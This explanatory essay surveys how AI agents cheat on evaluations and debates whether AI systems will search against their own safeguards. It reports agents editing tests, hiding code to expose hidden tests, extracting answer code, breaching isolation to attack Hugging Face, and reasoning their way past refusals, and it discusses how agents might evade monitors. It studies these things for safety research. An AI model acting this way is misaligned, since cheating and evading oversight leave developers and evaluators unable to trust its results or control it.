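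Other tests give very different rates. *CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives agents assignments in ten categories, including coding and mathematical research, and plants opportunities to cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Studies also define cheating differently. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of hacking tasks, counts any web search that names the challenge, while the closest earlier study counted only confirmed downloads of a written solution. Two studies may therefore report rates of 10% and 40% for much the same behaviour.

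### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

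In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

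| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose that on the longest tasks in a suite, a model succeeds honestly in a third of its runs, fails in a third and cheats in a third. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate on those tasks is 33%, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time must be shorter. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 67%, and that length is longer than any task in the suite. If the tester drops the cheating runs, the rate is 50%, but it is based on fewer runs. When METR dropped such runs, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

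METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It doubts that Sol is far ahead of other models, because the benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend both suggest otherwise. The 11.3-hour figure could be too high if some cheating went undetected, or too low because the usual rule records a failure when a model cheats on a task it could have solved honestly. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

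Sol cheated more than any other public model in METR's tests but ranked second of five in AISI's. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect the rate, so each ranking reflects the test as well as the model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's next capabilities update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

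### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made cheating easy to count by using tasks that an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. It started from programming tasks in which an agent writes code to match a description and tests check the code, then used a language model to change the tests so that they contradicted the description. If the description implies that f(2) should be 4, for example, the changed test might require 5. In a second version, the tests required both 4 and 5. The instructions told the agent to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

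The benchmark has 349 repairs to real software and 103 short programming problems, each in both versions. For the repairs, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered task that the known correct solution could still pass.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repairs with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong test. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or created an object that counted as equal to anything. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program that counted its own calls so that it could return two different outputs for the same input. These models are from 2025, so the exact rates are out of date.

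Zhong and colleagues also used the cheating runs to test monitors. Two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on repairs. One of them accepted an agent's explanation that the wrong behaviour kept the software compatible with older versions. AISI used a different monitor and estimated how much it misses from known examples of cheating, but errors of this size are a good reason to treat AISI's results as a lower bound.

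AISI accidentally misconfigured one of its hacking tests so that no agent could solve it. One agent then ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

In the most serious case, which also involved broken tasks, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal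 answers.

That reading is provisional. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

An impossible task is the worst case for an evaluator because an optimizer can pass only by exploiting one of the evaluator's errors. Cheating rates on such tasks will overstate how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists. But agents sometimes cheat even then. When Zhong and colleagues checked some of the runs that their monitors had flagged on the original, solvable tasks, most did involve cheating.

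### Attempts, rates and targets

In these cases, optimization led the systems to flaws that their designers had missed, without an outside attacker supplying the idea. METR had exposed its hidden tests by accident, and OpenAI had unintentionally let its agents communicate.

Little evidence shows how much search this took. Uesato and colleagues could compare their guided search with random testing. The rates from AISI and METR have no such baseline, because they count runs, not the options an agent tried within a run.

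In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues gave agents code repairs with contradictory tests. The average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38% when agents could submit again after seeing which tests had failed. Most of the cheating therefore didn't depend on repeated submissions, although agents could also run code before submitting. A test file that the agent can edit is an obvious weakness, not a rare error that only a long search would reveal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face searched far more, sharing experiments and ideas for days.

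None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. CheatBench plants opportunities to cheat, and AISI tests hacking ability under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations under those conditions in late July. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the accompanying technical paper, which counts 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two challenges. All of them failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. This is one of the few incidents for which the number of attempts has been published, but very few people use models under these conditions.

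In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that joined the exchange were at most about 6% of them. A developer who sampled a few dozen runs might have seen only one or two of these agents, or none. The attack needed only a small share of the agents because there were so many and they could work together. This is closer to Yampolskiy's argument from volume than to the worst-case argument, although the agents' search also played a part.

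The agents mostly targeted whatever determined their score. Some also bypassed limits meant to contain them, such as the isolation between OpenAI's agents, but METR interpreted this as a way to get a passing score. These cases are much weaker evidence about safeguards that don't affect the score.

### Refusals weakened by harmless training

A model can also get around its own refusals when it has no test to pass. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that developers had trained to reason in writing on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. They gave each model 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak or cover story, and another language model rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

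Fewer than 5% of the answers counted as harmful before the reasoning training, compared with 60% to 95% afterwards, depending on the model. The models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, they labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. In their reasoning, they often noted the problem and then supplied an innocent purpose that nobody had mentioned. For example, one model reasoned that a request for ways to steal shoppers' credit card details might come from a security professional testing a store's defences.

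Such excuses appeared in only about 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so they can't explain the whole increase. To test whether they have any effect, Yong and Bach stopped one model at each excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They measured activity inside the network that tracks how willing the model is to comply and how harmful it takes the request to be. After an excuse, the compliance measure rose and the harmfulness measure fell. After the rewritten sentence, neither changed much. Artificially raising the harmfulness measure also brought back refusals. This is fairly good evidence that the excuses have an effect, but it doesn't show how many harmful answers they caused.

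Self-jailbreaking is better described as damage that training for one skill did to a safeguard it didn't measure. Despite its name, it is hardly a search, because the training was not designed to reward harmful answers and the model gets no feedback on which excuses work better. It is also an average-case failure. A safeguard that fails on most plain requests would quickly fail an ordinary test, whereas the worst-case argument concerns safeguards that pass such tests.

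Yong and Bach repaired the damage in one model by retraining it with as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning among its 1,000 science and mathematics problems. The model then refused over 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. The reasoning in about 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

### What lowers the rate

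Clearer instructions can greatly reduce cheating, though not in every setting. Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions and the agent's options on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | GPT-5's cheating rate | Another model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions, short problems | 92% to 1% | o3: above 85% to 33% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions, repairs | 66% to 54% | Claude Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% |
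| An option to stop and ask for a person, repairs | 54% to 9% | o3: 49% to 12% |

Part of the first drop depends on what counts as cheating. The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, so an agent that satisfied a wrong test was arguably obeying. The strict instructions told it to stop if the tests were flawed, but GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the repairs. Giving GPT-5 the option to stop worked much better on these repairs, perhaps because it could then end an impossible task, but the option helped far less with Claude Opus 4.1.

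Removing the flaw also reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored the lost performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but it didn't stop other kinds of cheating. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench co-author, told IT Brew that plain rules such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating, but that smarter systems may find unintended ways around them.

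The evidence that training lowers the rate of cheating comes mostly from comparing models. In ImpossibleBench, newer Claude models cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. In tests across 25 scenarios by the safety company Gray Swan, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Differences this large between capable models suggest that capability doesn't make frequent cheating unavoidable. But the developers' training methods differ in many ways, and nobody outside the companies can tell which of those differences is responsible.

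A low rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. CheatBench warns that a low score means only that an agent didn't take the planted opportunities. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so overt, because OpenAI could detect and report it. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

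ImpossibleBench removes part of this uncertainty. Its tasks can't be passed honestly, so every pass counts as cheating, and an agent can't lower its measured cheating rate by hiding how it passed. But an agent that recognised the benchmark could still behave better there than in ordinary work.

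## Does an AI system search against its own safeguards?

Agents that cheat on tests have found flaws that nobody pointed out to them. This could result from greater capability in general, or from how developers build and train particular systems. Alignment researchers were arguing about this before such agents existed, often using the example of an imaginary AI whose makers want it to produce diamonds. Diamonds are easy to define, so the example sets aside the difficulty of defining what people value.

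### A planner and its value function

The argument that an AI system would search against its own safeguards starts from a common design for reinforcement learning agents. One network proposes actions, a second (the world model) predicts their results, and a third (the value network) estimates how good those results are. Before each move, the agent simulates many sequences of actions in the world model and chooses the one whose outcome the value network rates highest.

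Suppose the value network rates nearly all ordinary cases correctly but can't distinguish diamonds from an imitation, which people in this dispute call "liemonds". The agent could make far more liemonds than diamonds from the same resources, so the highest-rated plans are for making liemonds. The search selects for high ratings, so it would find these plans even if the agent had no hostile intent, and the agent has no way of knowing that its makers would object.

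Sören Mind (2017) argues in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"* that if a neural network estimates how much of a valued feature a situation contains, an AI can change the situation to maximize the estimate, much as an attacker changes an image's pixels. Mind calls this "just the standard problem of adversarial examples".

A broader version of the argument applies even to systems that don't plan. Every safeguard rests on assumptions, for instance that the training data contain nothing dangerous, and it fails only if one of them is false. Capable AI systems are good at working out what is true, so any false assumption becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. If developers delete every description of a dangerous technique from the data, a capable enough system might infer the technique from what is missing.

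Greater capability makes it more likely that a system could find a flaw in its safeguards, but whether it would use the flaw depends on what it is trying to do, just as a locksmith can know how to get into the neighbours' houses without doing it.

### When a helper supplies the training signal

Most plans for making an advanced AI system safe use other models to train or check it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI separates the ability to exploit these helper models from the incentive to do so. It assumes that outsiders can exploit every helper and rates how likely the main system is to exploit it too.

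| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Models that help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, improved by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
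| Tool for auditing the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

FAR.AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, but its reasons for them are useful. Training against a reward model raises the score that model gives, so it rewards the system for exploiting the reward model's errors. Imitation learning only trains the system to match demonstrations, which is safer but limits it to roughly human performance. A model that consults copies of itself has good information about its own weaknesses, but it also has a strong incentive to avoid questions that would make it fail.

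An auditing tool is harder to exploit because its verdict doesn't feed back into training and the system can't practise against it. FAR.AI warns that some pressure to evade the tool remains if developers use the verdict to stop a training run or change its settings. Developers who do this can end up searching for a system that the tool misses, without meaning to and without any help from the AI system. Suppose the tool misses a dangerous system 10% of the time, and a faulty training method makes every version dangerous. A developer who trains one version has a 10% chance of getting it past the tool, but the chance that at least one gets past rises to 88% if the developer keeps adjusting the settings and tries up to 20 versions, assuming the tool's errors are independent.

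FAR.AI worries less about a main system that outsiders can exploit but that otherwise does what its makers intend. It estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI favors research on alignment methods that work even when the helpers are vulnerable.

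### Why would it look for fakes?

The main reply to the planner argument is that an agent pursuing diamonds has no reason to search for liemonds. In training, it got diamonds by doing things like studying geology or visiting jewellers, so it tends to consider those plans. Making liemonds takes different steps, which training never rewarded. The agent might accept a liemond if somebody handed it one, but looking for loopholes in its own idea of a diamond has never helped it get diamonds. People also have values that a clever enough argument could exploit, but they rarely try to construct such an argument.

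How plausible this is depends on how the agent generates its plans. Suppose a planner weighs every possible plan h by its rating U(h) and picks it with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T),

where the sum runs over all plans and a lower T makes the planner favour high ratings more strongly. Imagine a trillion sound plans with a rating of 10 and one fake with a rating of 30. At T = 1, the planner picks the fake about 0.05% of the time. At T = 0.5, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. But if the planner instead draws 10,000 of these plans at random and takes the best, its chance of even meeting the fake is about one in 100 million. The evaluator and its error are the same throughout.

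Defenders of the reply expect real agents to work more like the second planner. They compare it to generating 10,000 realistic pictures and keeping the five that a face classifier rates highest. Those five would probably still show faces, although a gradient search over the pixels could find meaningless patterns with higher ratings. Gao and colleagues found some support for this view, since overoptimization did less damage when they picked the best of many answers than when they used reinforcement learning.

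However, training also changes what the action network proposes. If the value network overrates blue diamonds, training will push the action network towards blue ones, and the agent may start painting diamonds if it is in a room with a bucket of blue paint. The defenders answer that this can happen only with errors that came up in training, and that liemonds never came up.

That answer is weaker for an agent that can invent things. A person who values saving lives may wonder whether uploading minds to computers would count, without ever having been rewarded for that thought. An agent that can devise new ways to make diamonds can probably also think of liemonds, or fake diamonds. Leaving out most plans to save time doesn't help much either, unless the plans left out happen to include the fakes.

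The two sides also disagree about what correction during training would achieve. Suppose the agent finds a new trick every 100 training steps, and people need 50 steps to correct the value network. The habit of trying odd tricks then earns rewards about half the time, and the correction changes the value network without directly punishing the habit. But the habits that produce real diamonds earn rewards all the time, so they may crowd out the tricks. Neither side offers an experiment to test this.

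### Evaluation-child and value-child

Some researchers who make this reply agree with much of the worst-case argument. They doubt that anyone will build an evaluator, even for a simple goal, that withstands a capable search. They conclude that nobody should build an agent that aims for a high evaluation.

They illustrate this with a mother whose son is neglecting his schoolwork. She can make him care either about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (the "evaluation-child"), or about actually working hard and behaving well (the "value-child"). At first, the two children act alike, and the mother relaxes in both cases.

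As evaluation-child gets smarter, he learns more about how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so without realizing it she gives slightly better marks to plans that involve being near him. Evaluation-child starts spending less time on homework and more time near the gym teacher. Much later, he works out that if he writes certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head by 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a score of ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9. No other plan would score as high. Value-child may be just as clever, and his idea of hard work just as imprecise, but writing the symbols wouldn't be working hard, so he has no reason to write them.

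The objection is to agents that mainly or only optimize an evaluator's output. The evaluator can be inside the agent, which might be maximizing its own prediction of what a judge would think. A developer may still use a flawed evaluator in training, provided that the trained agent doesn't end up aiming at good evaluations. The objection applies to someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun, but not to someone who considers five plans for a day out and picks the one that sounds most fun.

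One argument for avoiding this design is that simple goals don't make it safer. A powerful search could fool an evaluator of diamond-making or dog-petting as easily as one that judges human welfare, which suggests that the problem is the design, not the complexity of the goal. The design also wastes effort, because one part of the system searches for ways to fool the other. The optimizer's curse is weaker when there are fewer options. A researcher who is in a bad mood when considering one of three projects may pick the wrong one, but a choice among three options can exploit only a limited amount of error.

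The same researchers consider several repairs and reject them:

- Developers could improve the evaluator as the agent improves. But judging plans isn't easier than producing them if the producer knows how the judge works and is aiming at its weaknesses.
- The agent could settle for any plan above a threshold. But many bad plans may pass it too.
- The agent could choose at random from the best few percent of some ordinary range of plans, a method called quantilization. But nobody knows which range and what percentage would yield mostly good plans.

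Shard theory treats values as influences, called shards, that affect decisions in certain situations. A person who likes sweets might buy some when hungry, or pick one up on seeing it. The person would still like sweets after losing one of these habits, and neither habit is a score that a search could maximize. On this view, an agent that can think about its own thinking would also avoid situations that corrupt its values, just as a man who knows he loses his temper in one particular holiday home can stay away from it.

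*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how training might produce such an agent. Developers would get the AI to value diamonds above all else early in training, then keep that value in place until the AI was smart enough to reflect on its own values. The proposal explicitly does not aim for an agent that maximizes the number of diamonds, which it describes as extremely hard to achieve.

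### Objections to value-child

The first problem is who decides what counts as a trick. If an AI's idea of diamonds includes liemonds, then by its own standards making liemonds is a clever way to get what it values, and it would have no reason to avoid them. The AI still conflicts with its makers, but this account no longer includes an evaluator that would make the conflict visible.

Critics also object that the story compares a flawed evaluation with a value that the mother has instilled successfully, when instilling exactly the right value may be no more realistic than building a perfect evaluator. Proponents answer that values don't have to be exact. One pupil may care a little more about grades and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school. But when a search is thorough, the evaluator has to be right about whichever plan it rates highest.

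This answer is convincing for agents with modest power and several competing aims. It is less convincing if value-child can reshape the world to contain more hard work, because the outcome then depends heavily on how he defines hard work. Proponents accept that a superintelligent agent's values matter and that other things could go wrong. They claim only that this failure, in which an agent searches for errors in its own evaluator, is avoidable.

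Others doubt that the recipe would produce a capable AI at all, and think that training focused on diamonds would yield an unintelligent robot that moves towards them. The two children are also hard to tell apart. An agent that protects its values has to predict how it will evaluate things, so finding a model of its evaluator in a network doesn't reveal which kind of agent it is.

The most serious problem for developers is that ordinary training may favour evaluation-child. Both children earn the same reward when the evaluator is right, but evaluation-child earns more when it is wrong. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model that kept solving problems would have earned less than one that wrote "Solution" and stopped. Developers who want value-child therefore need an evaluator whose errors rarely come up in training, or a way to correct those errors quickly. This is a much weaker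 requirement than an evaluator with no errors, but ordinary training may not meet it.

### Errors and choices

Other critics think the comparison with adversarial examples is little more than an aid to intuition. They argue that an attacker looks specifically for inputs the model gets wrong, whereas an AI system looks for options that score highly, and those scores may be correct. In their view, the two cases have little in common except that models make errors.

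Those errors can be ordinary. Suppose a classifier with two labels is 99% accurate, and somebody else has one that is 99.9% accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. The two will disagree on about 1.1% of inputs, and the weaker one will be wrong in about 10 of every 11 disagreements. The owner of the better classifier can therefore collect "adversarial examples" by running both on ordinary inputs. Under a definition this broad, a classifier would have to get every answer right to have no adversarial examples.

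The calculation concerns errors that an ordinary test would also find, since a random input has a 1% chance of being one. It doesn't explain why a gradient attack caused pictures to be mislabelled when thousands of random changes had not, but it shows that an attack can succeed without revealing anything beyond the known error rate.

These critics propose a test closer to the real worry. A program would receive noisy data about an unknown function, then either choose the option it estimates to have the highest true value or abstain. It would be scored on how far its choice fell short of the best option available. An adversarial example is a special case of this test, in which somebody has removed all but two options and picked one of them to cause an error. A program with more options can often fall back on one that is known to be good.

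The design experiments of Trabucco and colleagues come close to this test, and they support the critics, since an unprotected search did well on most of the tasks. *Constructing Goodhart* calls it surprisingly hard to construct a simple model in which optimizing an almost correct proxy is worse than not optimizing at all. An attack on a classifier is therefore poor evidence that a search for high scores will end badly, without some knowledge of which options the classifier overrates.

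### Is training an adversary?

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) rejects computer security as a model for alignment research. He argues that attackers adapt to a filter that blocks 99% of new attacks until it blocks almost none, whereas gradient descent won't adapt to defeat a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time. Pope concludes that such a method would be very close to a full solution.

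Pope also points out that users supplied the jailbreaks, and that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards them. In his view, perfect robustness can't be necessary for good values, because enough pain or exhaustion would make any person act badly. He thinks what matters is whether a system moves towards or away from the situations that would corrupt it. He cites conversations in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 expressed a preference against being manipulated. These stated preferences are weak evidence about behaviour, since the UK AI Security Institute later saw agents consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it.

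Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. His critics reply that this is why caution is needed. Training searches possible networks for one with low error or high reward. The search has no intentions, but the network it finds may look for loopholes, so developers have to ask in advance what kind of system their objective will produce.

Even at 99%, one in 100 systems would turn out badly, so the number of systems would also have to be limited. If a single failure could be catastrophic, 99% isn't close to a solution. But this risk comes from repetition, as in Yampolskiy's argument from volume, so Pope's claim that nothing is working against the method still holds.

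*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* defends the security comparison by imagining a bridge that, if engineers got it slightly wrong, would look for its own weak points and hide them until it could bring itself down. The post adds that partial oversight may only move the problem, just as prisoners digging a tunnel in one office will dig in the next one if guards start watching the first.

A commenter under the post replies that developers can try not to build a powerful adversary, for example by increasing capability in small steps and using each generation of systems to help design the next. Their safeguards would still need very low failure rates, but they wouldn't face an opponent. If a detector for hostile aims missed a case, that case could grow into an adversary, but until then nothing would be trying to fool the detector. The commenter assumes that capabilities improve gradually and would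 be much less optimistic about a sudden jump.

Another participant replies that Yudkowsky and his colleagues also think nobody should build such a system. They expect avoiding it to be most of the difficulty, because developers could easily end up with more optimization than they intended. They also think a powerful search for unusual solutions is dangerous even if nothing in it is hostile. Both sides want to avoid such a system, but they disagree about how likely developers are to create one by accident.

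### Language models that now plan

These arguments mostly predate AI agents. When ChatGPT was new, even people who expected planners to exploit their value functions made an exception for language models, which they thought had no planning module. On that view, a chatbot needed adversarial robustness only because members of the public would attack it.

That exception no longer holds. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length and to work as agents. Such a model can search by comparing several approaches and trying another when one fails, even if it has no separate planner or value network.

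The change doesn't settle whether the model resembles evaluation-child or value-child. Many agents in ImpossibleBench broke their instructions to pass a test, as evaluation-child would. But letting GPT-5 stop and ask for a person prevented most of its cheating on code repairs, and an agent that cared only about passing would have had little use for that option. These results fit a mixture of influences, including the pursuit of a passing score, better than a single aim. The large differences between developers' models suggest that training affects the mixture.

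### How an outside attacker differs

How much attack research applies to an AI system depends on the conditions under which each of them searches.

| | Outside attacker | Training against an evaluator | Agent at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cause a particular failure | Raise the score | Complete a task or pursue another aim |
| Access | From outputs only to full weights | Usually the score alone | Files, tools and perhaps some knowledge of the safeguard |
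| Feedback | Can usually check whether the attack worked | A score for each output, but not its true value | Results of its actions, and often nothing from a monitor |
| Number of tries | Up to hundreds of thousands of queries | Every output scored in the training run | Many in its own reasoning, perhaps few against a live monitor |
| Range of options | Small changes to a picture, or any text | Outputs that the model already has some chance of producing | Any sequence of actions that it can think of and carry out |
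| Risk of detection | Flags and bans, unless it has a private copy | Depends on whether developers check true value | Logs and alarms, if anyone reads them |

### Training that rewards pleasing an evaluator

The experiments with reward models and judges are the best evidence for this case, because they measured true value while training or selection raised the score. The Go adversary is also a fairly close match. Gradient attacks and jailbreaks show that evaluators have errors, but not that training will reach them, because training starts from ordinary outputs and usually has no access to the evaluator's gradient.

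The argument assumes that training can move the model from what it already writes to overrated outputs, and that these outputs are worse than the ones they replace. Both assumptions held for the judge that accepted "Solution". For the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied, they held only after a period of real improvement.

Fresh human feedback could weaken the assumption by correcting the errors that training has exploited. After enough rounds, the reward model might have few errors left that the system can find. A more robust reward model would then mainly reduce the number of rounds needed. Fresh feedback works only if people recognize the bad outputs. FAR.AI warns in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that the system could find exploits faster than people correct them, or learn to trick people as well. The nine rounds of attack and defence with KataGo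 are also a discouraging precedent, although the attacker there was a separate program trained to win.

### A planner that maximizes a learned value

Evidence from gradient attacks on images applies best to a planner that can use the gradient of its own value network. The design experiments are closer evidence, because changing a plan, like changing a design, can actually improve it, but their results were mixed. Errors in the world model can also mislead a planner, and the mathematics of heavy-tailed errors applies to both the world model and the value network.

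The argument must assume that the agent compares a very wide range of plans by a single number. Defenders of value-child deny that capable agents will work this way. Developers can also build a planner that stays close to familiar behaviour, as Diffuser does, though it may then miss good plans that look unusual.

Researchers could test this assumption by giving the same agent more and more time to plan and measuring the true value of what it chose. If true value rose and then fell while the predicted value kept rising, the agent would be exploiting its evaluator. If true value kept rising, either the search would be avoiding the evaluator's errors or those errors wouldn't matter at that level of search.

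### An agent whose aim a safeguard obstructs

An agent trying to do something a monitor would block is in much the same position as an outside attacker, so research on jailbreaks and adaptive attacks applies most directly to this case. Language models can search for such attacks, at least when people ask them to, as they did for Nasr and colleagues.

An agent might have an advantage over an outsider in getting past a monitor. Attacks on image classifiers transferred best between networks with similar training, so an agent and a monitor trained by the same developer may make the same mistakes. The agent could then test an idea on its own judgement before trying it on the monitor. This is a conjecture, and the agent may not know how the monitor works.

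The agent's main disadvantage is that it may get caught. The automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers set off a very large number of flags, and an agent that had to learn from its failures under live monitoring would get far fewer attempts.

This argument assumes that the agent has an aim that the safeguard obstructs, and that it pursues this aim despite its training. Evidence on this comes from the behaviour of agents rather than from jailbreaks by outsiders, however many succeed. That behaviour suggests that the aim needn't be exotic or hostile, because a limit can also obstruct an agent that is determined to finish an ordinary task. METR thinks that the OpenAI agents that bypassed their isolation were mainly looking for a way to pass their test.

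The evidence is still thin, because those agents had limits that were easy to bypass and little reason to expect that anyone would stop them. A more informative experiment would give agents a task that is much easier to finish by breaking a rule, place a monitor between them and that shortcut, and exclude its verdicts from both scoring and training. Researchers could count how many agents tried to get past the monitor and how many stopped after the first alarm.
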